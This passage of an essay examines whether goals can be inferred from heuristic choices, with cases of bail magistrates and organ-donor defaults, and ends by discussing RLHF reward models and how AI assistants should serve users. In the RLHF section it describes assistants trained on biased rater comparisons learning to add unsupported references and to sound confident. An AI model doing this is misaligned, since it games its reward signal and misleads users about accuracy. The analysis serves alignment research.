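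Belousov and colleagues conclude that what look like separate heuristics are really the optimal solution to a control problem. Their simulations support a narrower claim, that someone who wanted only to catch the ball reliably and with little effort would often look as if he were following a heuristic. They don't show that fielders calculate such a solution. The simulated fielder's predictions also relied on a roughly parabolic flight path, whereas Gigerenzer and Brighton had argued that air resistance, wind and spin make real flights too complicated to predict. And the uncertainty term counts every moment of the flight, which gives the simulated fielder a reason to keep watching the ball. The researchers added that feature to make up for a simplification in the planning, and some of the agreement with the heuristics may depend on it.

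The derivation also shows how hard it is to infer the purpose of a run from its path. In the simulations, the fielder relied on prediction when its forecasts were good and its reactions slow, and looked at the ball more often when its forecasts were poor. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) finds a similar range of behaviour by changing the objective. If the pursuer has to reach a moving target and only effort is penalised, the best policy is to head for where the target will be. If the objective has other terms, such as one for staying close to the target along the way, the best policy can be closer to chasing the target's present position. An observer therefore can't tell from the path alone whether someone chasing a target is unsure where it will go or likes to be near it.

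### Magistrates who follow the prosecution

When an English court adjourns a case, magistrates decide whether the defendant goes free until the next hearing, goes free on conditions, or waits in custody. Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, studied these decisions in hypothetical and real cases. A rule called the matching heuristic described them best. A magistrate who uses it ignores most of the information about the case, going down a short list of warning signs and making a strict decision at the first one that applies. If none applies, the defendant goes free unconditionally.

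Dhami's later paper, *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), tested the rule on bail decisions in two London courts. In both courts, the rule predicted decisions better than a model that weighed the whole case, as due process requires. The magistrates relied on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided, which Dhami described as "passing the buck". Those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case.

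On that reading, magistrates have the goal of protecting themselves. If a released defendant commits a crime, a magistrate who went against the prosecution will be held responsible, while one who agreed with everybody else can share the blame. But other goals would lead to the same decisions. A magistrate may believe that the police know things about the defendant that the court doesn't. She may want to get through a long list of cases, or think that a defendant should be treated the same at each hearing unless something has changed.

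Such motives can coincide completely, as a small calculation shows. Suppose two magistrates both dislike locking people up, so each loses 0.5 points for detaining someone.

| | Self-protecting magistrate | Public-minded magistrate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crime if the prosecution wants custody | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of a crime if it does not | 5% | 2% |
| Loss from a crime after releasing against its wishes | 20 | 5 |
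| Loss from a crime after releasing with its agreement | 2 | 5 |
| Expected loss from releasing against its wishes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected loss from releasing with its agreement | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The probabilities are each magistrate's own beliefs. Both magistrates detain a defendant whenever the prosecution asks for it and release him otherwise. Because their expected losses are the same in every case, even their occasional mistakes would follow the same pattern, and we could not tell them apart however many decisions we observed. They would react differently to convincing evidence that 5 per cent of released defendants commit a crime regardless of what the prosecution asks for. The public-minded magistrate would then expect to lose 0.25 points by releasing any defendant and would release them all, while the self-protecting one would still do what the prosecution asks.

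Dhami's finding that earlier decisions had little to do with the case is therefore weaker evidence of buck-passing than it seems. It suggests that the magistrates relied on a poor guide, perhaps without knowing it. Asking them would not settle whether they were passing the buck either. In the 2001 research, some magistrates used cues that the law on bail does not mention but did not report them as influential, and all of them were highly confident in their decisions.

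A 2008 study of two traffic judges in a large Israeli town did not replicate the simple rule's advantage over weighing the case. The researchers coded 639 closed cases, combined fines, licence suspensions and prison terms into one index of severity, and split it at the median so that guessing would be right half the time. They fitted the matching heuristic and a weighted sum to half of the cases and tested both on the other half, repeating this 50 times. Dhami's version of the heuristic predicted significantly worse than a well-specified weighted sum. After the researchers improved how it picked its warning signs, the two did about equally well. The heuristic used fewer than two facts per case on average, and the weighted sum used six to nine.

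This counts against any general claim that simple rules describe judges better. It is weaker evidence about the London magistrates, because the facts coded for the traffic cases, such as the driver's age and record, did not include anyone else's recommendation. The judges had nobody's decision to copy, or at least none that the models could detect. The heuristic was also right only about 61 per cent of the time, so an observer who used it to infer a judge's priorities would have only weak evidence. Both judges' comments in court suggested that they were trying to educate and to deter, but they declined to discuss with the researchers how they reached their decisions.

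### Donors by default

Gigerenzer cites figures from Johnson and Goldstein's 2003 study in which 99.9 per cent of people in France and Austria are potential organ donors, but only 12 per cent of Germans and about 28 per cent of Americans are. An observer who applied the noisy-optimal model with β equal to 1 would infer that the average French person values being a donor 6.9 points more than not being one, and that the average German values it 2 points less. The observer might then try to explain the difference by religion, selfishness or trust in doctors.

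Gigerenzer's explanation is that most people in all these countries follow the same rule of doing nothing if there is a default. French and Austrian law presumes consent unless a person opts out, and German law presumes the opposite. The Dutch government once sent 12 million letters about donation to a population of 16 million. The letters had practically no effect, although only 16 per cent of the Dutch said in a survey that they were unwilling to donate. In Denmark, 69 per cent said they would donate, but about 4 per cent were registered.

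Johnson and Goldstein also asked Americans online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their donor status. More than 80 per cent chose to be donors when that was the default, and about half as many did when the default was not to be a donor. With no default, a large majority signed up. Switching from the default took no more effort than keeping it, so laziness can't be the whole explanation.

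An observer who knew about the rule could do much better than the noisy-optimal model. Suppose that some people always keep the default and the rest choose as they please. If 80 per cent are donors under one default and 40 per cent under the other, the 40-point difference is the share who always keep the default. The remaining 60 per cent include the 40 per cent who become donors under either default, so two thirds of those who choose want to donate. That fits the result without a default reasonably well. But the observer still can't tell what the people who always keep the default want.

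The surveys suggest that many of them have a preference and fail to act on it. In the German town of Schönau, nearly half of the citizens had strongly opposed the introduction of green electricity, yet almost all of them kept it once it was the default. In towns where conventional electricity was the default, only about 1 per cent switched to green. Some people probably had no view about organ donation until they were surveyed, so their answers are weak evidence of what they wanted beforehand. Others may simply want to do what is normal where they live.

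Gigerenzer favours something close to that last possibility. He proposes that following defaults helps hold a society together by making people behave alike. This may explain why the rule is common, but a person who leaves a form unchanged isn't necessarily trying to strengthen society. In the online experiment, people made their choice for an imaginary move and had nobody to coordinate with. They may have taken the default as a recommendation, or preferred not to think about death. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

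Governments have a clearer goal, which is to get more organs to patients who need them. Gigerenzer argued in 2010 that better defaults could save thousands of lives a year, and cited an estimate that donation rates were 25 to 30 per cent higher on average in countries with presumed consent, after allowing for other differences. But in *Do Organ Donations Increase After the Switch to an Opt-out Default?*, Morais describes a later longitudinal study of countries, from the same institute, which suggests that changing the default may not be the effective solution many had hoped for. When countries are compared, other national differences can look like effects of the law, so a study of what happens after a switch is probably the better guide.

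The psychologist Ralph Hertwig told a committee of the German parliament that an opt-out organ donation law can leave it unclear what a dead person wanted, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Opt-out defaults do not increase donation rates but can create uncertainty*. Someone who signed a donor card has left evidence of her wishes, but someone who never opted out may have agreed, objected or never thought about it. Doctors and relatives must then infer her wishes from her behavior, as an inverse planner does, because they can no longer ask her.

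### Whose criterion the rule serves

The argument that a heuristic leaves no goal to infer has three steps:

1. Inverse planning explains behaviour by a reward function, which the person's planner takes as its input.
2. A person who follows a heuristic applies a rule in which no reward appears, as in Todd and Gigerenzer's formula.
3. Any reward function inferred from her behaviour therefore describes nothing about her.

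The second step is often true of a single choice. A fielder watching the angle need not be thinking about the value of a catch. But he may have learned the rule because it led to catches, just as Rieskamp and Otto's bank consultants changed rules when the feedback changed. The conclusion doesn't follow if what he wants explains why he uses this rule rather than another.

Ecological rationality also needs goals. Gigerenzer writes that its question is where one strategy does better than another "as measured by some currency", and without a currency no heuristic could succeed or fail. He also insists that a heuristic is different from its goal, again using the example of parents who divide their time equally every day. Their rule fails if their goal is to give each child the same amount of time over a whole childhood, but we can call this a failure only if we assume they have that goal.

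The currency need not be the person's own, however. A research report from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development describes the goals that define ecological rationality as fast, frugal and fairly accurate decisions. For social settings it adds others, such as choosing an option that one can defend or that creates a consensus. A magistrate who copies the prosecution does well by the standards of speed and defensibility, and badly by the standard of due process. The possible criteria differ in each of the three cases:

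| Rule | The person's possible goal | The institution's goal | What researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the angle of gaze | Catch the ball | Win the match | Whether the run fits the rule |
| Copy earlier bail decisions | Avoid blame, save time or protect the public | Due process | Whether the rule predicts the decision |
| Keep the default | To donate, to conform, or perhaps none | More transplants | How many people are registered |

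Gigerenzer and Dhami judge the magistrates by different criteria. He lists them among the experts who he thinks make better decisions by relying on heuristics. She concluded from her own research that their behaviour broke the principles of due process and that somebody needed to intervene. Predicting bail decisions well can't settle which view is right, because it shows only which rule the magistrates followed. Gigerenzer's list also includes professional burglars, most of whom choose their targets by take-the-best. Few people would call the burglars' decisions better without saying for whom, though the rule may serve the burglars very well.

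Defenders of inverse planning could answer that their models need only include the right goals, such as avoiding blame or conforming. Adding goals helps in some cases, but it can be taken too far. In one of Stanley Milgram's experiments, 65 per cent of participants followed an experimenter's instructions to give another person what seemed to be electric shocks, all the way up to 450 volts. Psychiatrists whom Milgram asked beforehand expected 0.1 per cent to obey. They probably reasoned from what ordinary people want, and if so, their method failed badly. Gigerenzer suggests that the participants followed a rule of doing what an authority asks.

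An observer could now add a reward for obeying and predict the result correctly. But an observer who adds a reward for following every rule they discover ends up with something like the greedy pair described earlier, which gives a person one point for whatever she does. The new reward is informative only if it also explains something else, for example that the participants would pay to avoid disappointing the experimenter, or felt relieved when he let them stop.

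The best evidence that a goal belongs to a person is therefore what she does when her rule stops serving it. A fielder who turns his back on the ball to catch it passes this test. If a magistrate stopped copying the prosecution on learning that its requests predicted nothing, that would be evidence that protecting the public was her own goal. Many people never face such a test. A citizen who keeps the default may never find out that it conflicts with what she told a survey, and a magistrate may get little feedback on whether detaining someone was necessary. In such cases an observer should seriously consider that the rule may have a function for somebody else and no purpose for the person who follows it.

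Sticking with a failing rule doesn't prove that a person lacks the goal, though, because she may not notice the failure or know a better rule.

### Whether the model has to describe the process

Another defence of inverse planning is that it does not matter that nobody computes a reward function. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory should be judged by its predictions, not by how realistic its assumptions are. People may behave as if they maximised utility without calculating it. On this view, a reward function is a summary of behaviour, and the no-goal argument fails at its first step.

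Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, argue against this defence. Their main target is behavioural economics, which is meant to be more psychologically realistic than older economic theory but, they argue, mostly adds parameters to it. One of their examples is Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of fairness, which gives people a utility function with separate weights for their own payoff, for being ahead of others and for being behind. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. When people reject unequal offers, economists infer that the fairness weights are not zero and then explain the rejections by a concern for fairness, which Berg and Gigerenzer call barely more than circular.

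The same complaint applies to inverse planning, which also infers a reward function from choices and then uses it to explain them. A good reply is that the explanation is not circular if weights estimated in one setting predict choices in another. But Berg and Gigerenzer cite a critique by Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked, who found that Fehr and Schmidt had used inconsistent estimates for different data sets.

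They also object to the assumption in standard utility functions that enough of one good can make up for losing some of any other. If a person's utility depends on ice cream and time with her grandmother, this assumption implies that some quantity of ice cream would compensate her for losing nearly all of that time. Similarly, a house buyer may refuse to consider anything under 2,000 square feet, while the standard function implies that a low enough price would change her mind. The grandmother example is persuasive, but the house example may not show what the buyer values. Comparing 20 houses on 10 features, pair by pair, takes 1,900 comparisons, so she may set a minimum size only to shorten the list and be delighted with a smaller house at half the price.

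Berg and Gigerenzer also ask whether a person needs preferences at all to be rational in the sense they care about. They want to judge decisions by results, and say they know of no study in which people who violate the axioms of rational choice earn less, live shorter lives or are less happy. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats inconsistency as harmful in itself. But income, health and happiness are also criteria, and Berg and Gigerenzer chose them. They are safe choices because nearly everyone wants them, so the proposal seems to rely on the preferences that Berg and Gigerenzer are trying to do without.

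The economist Barton Lipman offered a more careful version of the as-if defence. He argued that a modeller can use the solution to a very hard problem to describe a person with limited abilities without claiming that she solved it. Berg and Gigerenzer reply that this is Friedman's argument again. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, give a more practical reason to model the process. They think heuristics should reflect how people actually think, so that researchers can predict behaviour in advance and not just explain it afterwards.

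Which kind of model predicts better differs between the fielder and the donors. On ordinary balls, the gaze heuristic and the optimal-control model predict much the same run. On a ball far over the fielder's head, the optimal-control model, which starts from the goal, predicts that he will turn and sprint, as good outfielders reportedly do. The heuristic does not predict this, so the as-if model does better in a new situation than the supposedly realistic one. For organ donation, the simple rule does better because it correctly predicts that consent will shift when the default changes, whereas a model that assumes a fixed taste for or against donating predicts that consent will stay the same.

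A model that ignores the decision process can therefore predict well where people adjust their methods to reach a goal, but will probably fail where they keep the same method regardless of the results. Even perfect predictions would not show whose goal the model had found. A reward for agreeing with the prosecution might predict a magistrate's bail decisions next month very accurately, but it would do so equally well whether she wanted to agree, her workload left her no time to do anything else, or she had picked up the habit from colleagues and never thought about it.

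## What should an AI assistant serve when choices come from heuristics?

An assistant often has to act before anyone knows whether a user's rule serves one of her own goals. The developers of many AI assistants have also already made an assumption about how people choose, because they built the noisy-optimal model into training.

### What training on comparisons assumes

Companies train language models partly by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a second network, called a reward model, that gives each answer a score r to account for these comparisons. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model:

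P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the noisy-optimal model for two options, the same formula that the observer in an earlier section fitted to the tenant's choices of flats. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) counts RLHF among the methods that treat human preferences as a reward function. It also includes direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

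Suppose the raters are supposed to pick the more accurate answer but have no time to check facts, so 80 per cent of them pick whichever answer cites more references. The fitted model will then score that answer about 1.4 points higher than an equally accurate one, and hiring more raters would make this estimate more precise without removing the bias. Training on these scores will encourage the assistant to add references whether or not they support anything.

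Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters usually judge whether an answer meets a standard, such as truthfulness or harmlessness, rather than report what they want for themselves. This makes some errors easier to find. If the standard is accuracy, developers can check a sample of answers against the facts and discover that raters were judging accuracy by the number of references. Developers have no comparable check for helpfulness.

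### How language models interpret people's choices

Developers don't write down what a language model should assume about human choice, so researchers have to test for it. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared five models' predictions with people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the higher expected value. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with that rule and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to people's choices.

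They also tested whether models could infer preferences from choices. The models compared 47 decisions in which someone had chosen one set of sweets over others, and judged which suggested the strongest liking for a particular sweet. For example, choosing it over two other sweets together is better evidence than choosing it over one. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. This shows that GPT-4o interprets choices much as people do, but not that either interpretation is right, because the test had no independent measure of what the chooser liked.

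*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a case where a choice was misinterpreted. Language models learned that people had chosen "28 Tenits over 26 Tanas". The larger amount fully explains this choice, but ChatGPT-4o concluded every time that people preferred Tenits as a currency. The models then favoured options paid in the chosen currency, nearly as strongly as when people did prefer it (an effect size of 0.72, compared with 0.82).

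Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and ChatGPT-4o dates from the same year, so newer models may make different assumptions. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that language models' own decisions generally followed expected utility, which is a separate question from how they interpret people's decisions.

Liu and colleagues suggest training some models to meet people's expectations and others to simulate people's behaviour. An assistant that infers goals seems to need both abilities. Its user will expect it to calculate correctly, but it also has to recognise when she has not done so herself.

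### Four ways to help one customer

Suppose a man renews his electricity contract every year by taking the lowest price per unit. In his home town, every supplier adds the same fixed charge, so this rule always finds him the lowest bill. He then moves to a city where the fixed charges differ, and has to choose between two contracts:

| | Price per unit | Fixed charge | Bill for 1,500 units | Bill for 5,000 units |
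|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract A | 20p | £300 | £600 | £1,300 |
| Contract B | 25p | £100 | £475 | £1,350 |

He uses 1,500 units a year but would use 5,000 if he bought an electric car. His rule leads him to choose contract A in either case. Without the car, contract A costs him £125 a year more than he needs to pay.

**Maximise the fitted reward.** An assistant that fits a reward function to his past choices could recommend either contract. In his home town, the contract with the lower unit price always had the lower bill too, so rewarding low unit prices and rewarding low bills explain his choices there equally well. The assistant will pick A if its developers defined the reward over unit prices, and B if they defined it over bills. Observing him in the city would make the inference worse. Under the noisy-optimal model, each choice of A would be evidence that he cared about unit prices,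 because someone who cared about his bill would seldom overpay by £125.

**The assistant could serve the criterion he states.** If he says he wants the lowest bill, the assistant can work out both bills from his past use and choose B, without a theory of how he makes decisions. But what he states may depend on the conversation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with a system, so the system can satisfy the preferences they express by influencing what they come to want. If the assistant first asked whether he wanted to save money, he might say yes without considering whether he also cared about customer service or green electricity.

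**The assistant could reproduce his rule.** Ortmann and Spiliopoulos cite an argument by Gigerenzer and Thomas Sturm that a heuristic suited to its environment can be both how people choose and how they should choose. In his home town, an assistant that copied the rule would have found the cheapest contract every year, and he could easily have checked its work. In the city, it would copy an expensive mistake. The rule mainly saved him some arithmetic, which the assistant can do with almost no effort. The policy makes more sense when nobody can calculate the outcome, as in choosing a career, because a simple rule may then do as well as an elaborate forecast.

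**An assistant can stay uncertain and ask.** If it is unsure of his goals and plans, as in an assistance game, it can consider why A might suit him. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that he will buy the car. If it picks B without asking, his expected loss is 20 per cent of £50, or £10. If it picks A, his expected loss is 80 per cent of £125, or £100. It should therefore ask about the car if he would mind the question less than losing £10, and otherwise pick B.

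He may use the same heuristic to answer the assistant's questions. If the assistant asks whether he prefers to pay 20p or 25p, he will say 20p, and the assistant will learn nothing new. A question about the car, or about two yearly bills, would be more informative. The assistant also has to be uncertain about how he chooses. If it is unsure of his goal but sure that he is noisily optimal, it can soon become confident of the wrong goal, as the tenant's observer did.

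This man would do best with an assistant that used his stated criterion and asked about the car. That solution requires a goal that he can state and the assistant can measure, as it can with the electricity bill, but many choices don't have one.

### Is there a true preference beneath the mistakes?

Economists face the same problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. Traditionally, they assumed that people have consistent preferences and are better off when those preferences are satisfied. If people's choices are inconsistent, economists need another way to decide what is good for them.

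Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept that we can reasonably call it a mistake to pay more than necessary for the same electricity. They object to calling choices mistakes when the options have no such objective ranking. In one experiment, Kahneman and two colleagues asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked whether they would sell it for the same sums. The median value was $3.12 for choosers and $7.12 for sellers, although both groups would leave with either the mug or the money. Having just received a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but we can't tell from this which price is the mistake.

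Many behavioural economists treat the inconsistency as an error and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full information, attention and self-control. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. One version closely resembles inverse planning. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about medical risks. Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues proposed fitting prospect theory to her answers, removing the parts that distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses, and using the remaining utility function to choose the treatment with the highest expected utility.

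This method could explain the gap in mug prices by weighting losses about 2.3 times as heavily as gains. Removing the extra weight leaves $3.12 as the true value. But someone who believed that people undervalue things they have never owned could correct the lower price instead and arrive at $7.12.

The doctor might make a more serious error if the patient answered by minimax because she dreaded the worst outcome. Her dread could show up as extreme probability weights, which the doctor would then remove as a bias.

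Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without explaining how this inner agent forms its preferences. In their example, Joe is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria when it is displayed prominently. SuperReasoner is just like Joe except that he has perfect information and self-control and a far better memory and intellect. It isn't obvious why the cake's position would stop affecting him. He would know everything about the cake's ingredients and its effect on his health, but not how much he should want it.

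*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that purification doesn't need an inner agent if it relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how well she reasons. An outsider could then look for a coherent set of preferences without assuming that an inner agent already held them. This avoids the implausible psychology but doesn't solve the mug problem, because valuing a mug at $3.12 in both situations is as coherent as valuing it at $7.12 in both.

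The main weakness of Infante and colleagues' position is that it gives an assistant little to act on. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who introduced the cafeteria example, stress that its director has to put something at the front of the counter. An assistant likewise has to list options in some order, and that order may affect the choice even if the user has no preference to discover. According to Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, Sugden would instead base economics on contractarianism, the view that people's agreement is what justifies an arrangement. Joe might well agree to a cafeteria that offered many dishes and left the choice to him, but an assistant that did only this would be of little use to someone who wanted help with a difficult choice.

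### Judging welfare from a model of the choice

Manzini and Mariotti (2014) argue in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality* that policymakers who observe inconsistent choices should model how people make them. They contrast this with approaches that use no such model. Infante and colleagues describe one such approach, by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. It respects a person's choice between two things only if the choice stays the same when irrelevant circumstances change, and it can first discard choices made when the person could not attend to the information or process it properly.

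Suppose Joe takes cake when it comes before fruit on the counter, and fruit when fruit comes first. Without a model of how he chooses, we can't use Bernheim and Rangel's approach to tell which is better for him. But if we know that he walks along the counter and takes the first thing he finds acceptable, we can infer that he finds both acceptable. The cafeteria could then put fruit first without giving him anything he finds unacceptable.

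Such models can be tested. In *Categorize then choose*, Manzini and Mariotti show that people who sort the options into categories before choosing never reverse their preferences in certain ways, so observing one of those reversals would refute their model. In *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, Rees-Jones (2024) writes that economists increasingly combine a model of people's welfare with a model of what leads people to choose unwisely.

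Models with different implications for welfare can fit the same choices. Joe might be taking the first acceptable dish he sees, or seeing a dish first might make him want it. His choices would be the same either way, but under the second explanation, moving the fruit forward would change what he wants. Someone who thinks it wrong to influence a person's desires might accept the new arrangement under the first explanation and object to it under the second. Economists could look for other evidence, such as whether Joe regrets his choice, but they would still have to decide whether regret shows that the choice was a mistake.

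### Following the norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers stop treating a user's preferences as the target. One of their reasons is that a list of known heuristics and biases may leave out important ones, so an assistant that relied on it would still misread people. Another is that preferences change over time and depend on context. They accept fitted rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually say how they would trade price against quality. They think a general assistant should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects should agree on.

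They suggest that a good assistant should not assume that a preference from one context applies in another. When two options are hard to compare, it should help the user make an informed choice instead of pretending to know which is better. It should also respect her values, let them develop without manipulating her, and refuse to help her harm others.

Under these norms, the assistant would not assume that the man still wanted the lowest unit price after he moved to the city. A more specific norm, that advisers should compare total costs, would lead the assistant to recommend B without estimating his reward function. Human advisers often work this way and can give a stranger good advice about electricity after asking a few questions.

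Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot give a definitive list of norms and that society will have to decide on one. The norms can also conflict. If the man saw both bills, had no plans to buy a car and still wanted A, an assistant that respected his autonomy would sign him up, but one that put his finances first would try to dissuade him.

Their proposal may bring back the same problem, because it would train assistants to comply with human judgements about ideal assistance, and raters may make those judgements by heuristics too. If raters take a confident tone as a sign of good advice, the assistant will learn to sound confident, even though the norms require it to admit uncertainty. Developers would need to check the raters' judgements against other evidence, such as whether users were satisfied with the advice a year later.

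### Teaching people better rules

An assistant could also teach the man to choose better himself. In 2017, Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argued for this kind of help, which they call boosting. A boost improves people's ability to make decisions, whereas a nudge, such as moving the fruit to the front of the counter, changes how the options appear.

The man needs to add only one step to his rule, which is to multiply the unit price by the number of units he expects to use and then add the fixed charge. This would work in his home town and in the city, with or without the car. It would also let him check the assistant's advice, which matters if suppliers pay the assistant's company for new customers. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos repeat a warning by the economist John Cochrane that portraying people as incompetent and in need of help creates a moral hazard, because those who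 offer the help may abuse it.

People can judge better when information comes in a suitable form. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos report that how well people handle statistics depends crucially on how researchers present them, for example as frequencies or probabilities. An assistant could explain the blue cab problem by counting accidents, so that the user could see for herself that the cab was probably green.

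Boosting can also make a person's choices more informative. If the man has learned to compare bills and still takes A, he probably has some other reason, and the assistant can ask what it is. Before the lesson, the same choice might have reflected only his old rule.

Learning takes time and effort, however, and people often use heuristics to save both. Someone who asks an assistant to handle his electricity contract may not want a lesson about fixed charges, and he may be right to skip it for a decision he makes once a year. Boosting also requires a standard for judging whether the new rule is better. The man's new rule is better if he wants a lower bill, but an assistant could not teach the students a better way to price a mug without knowing whether $3.12 or $7.12 was the mistake.
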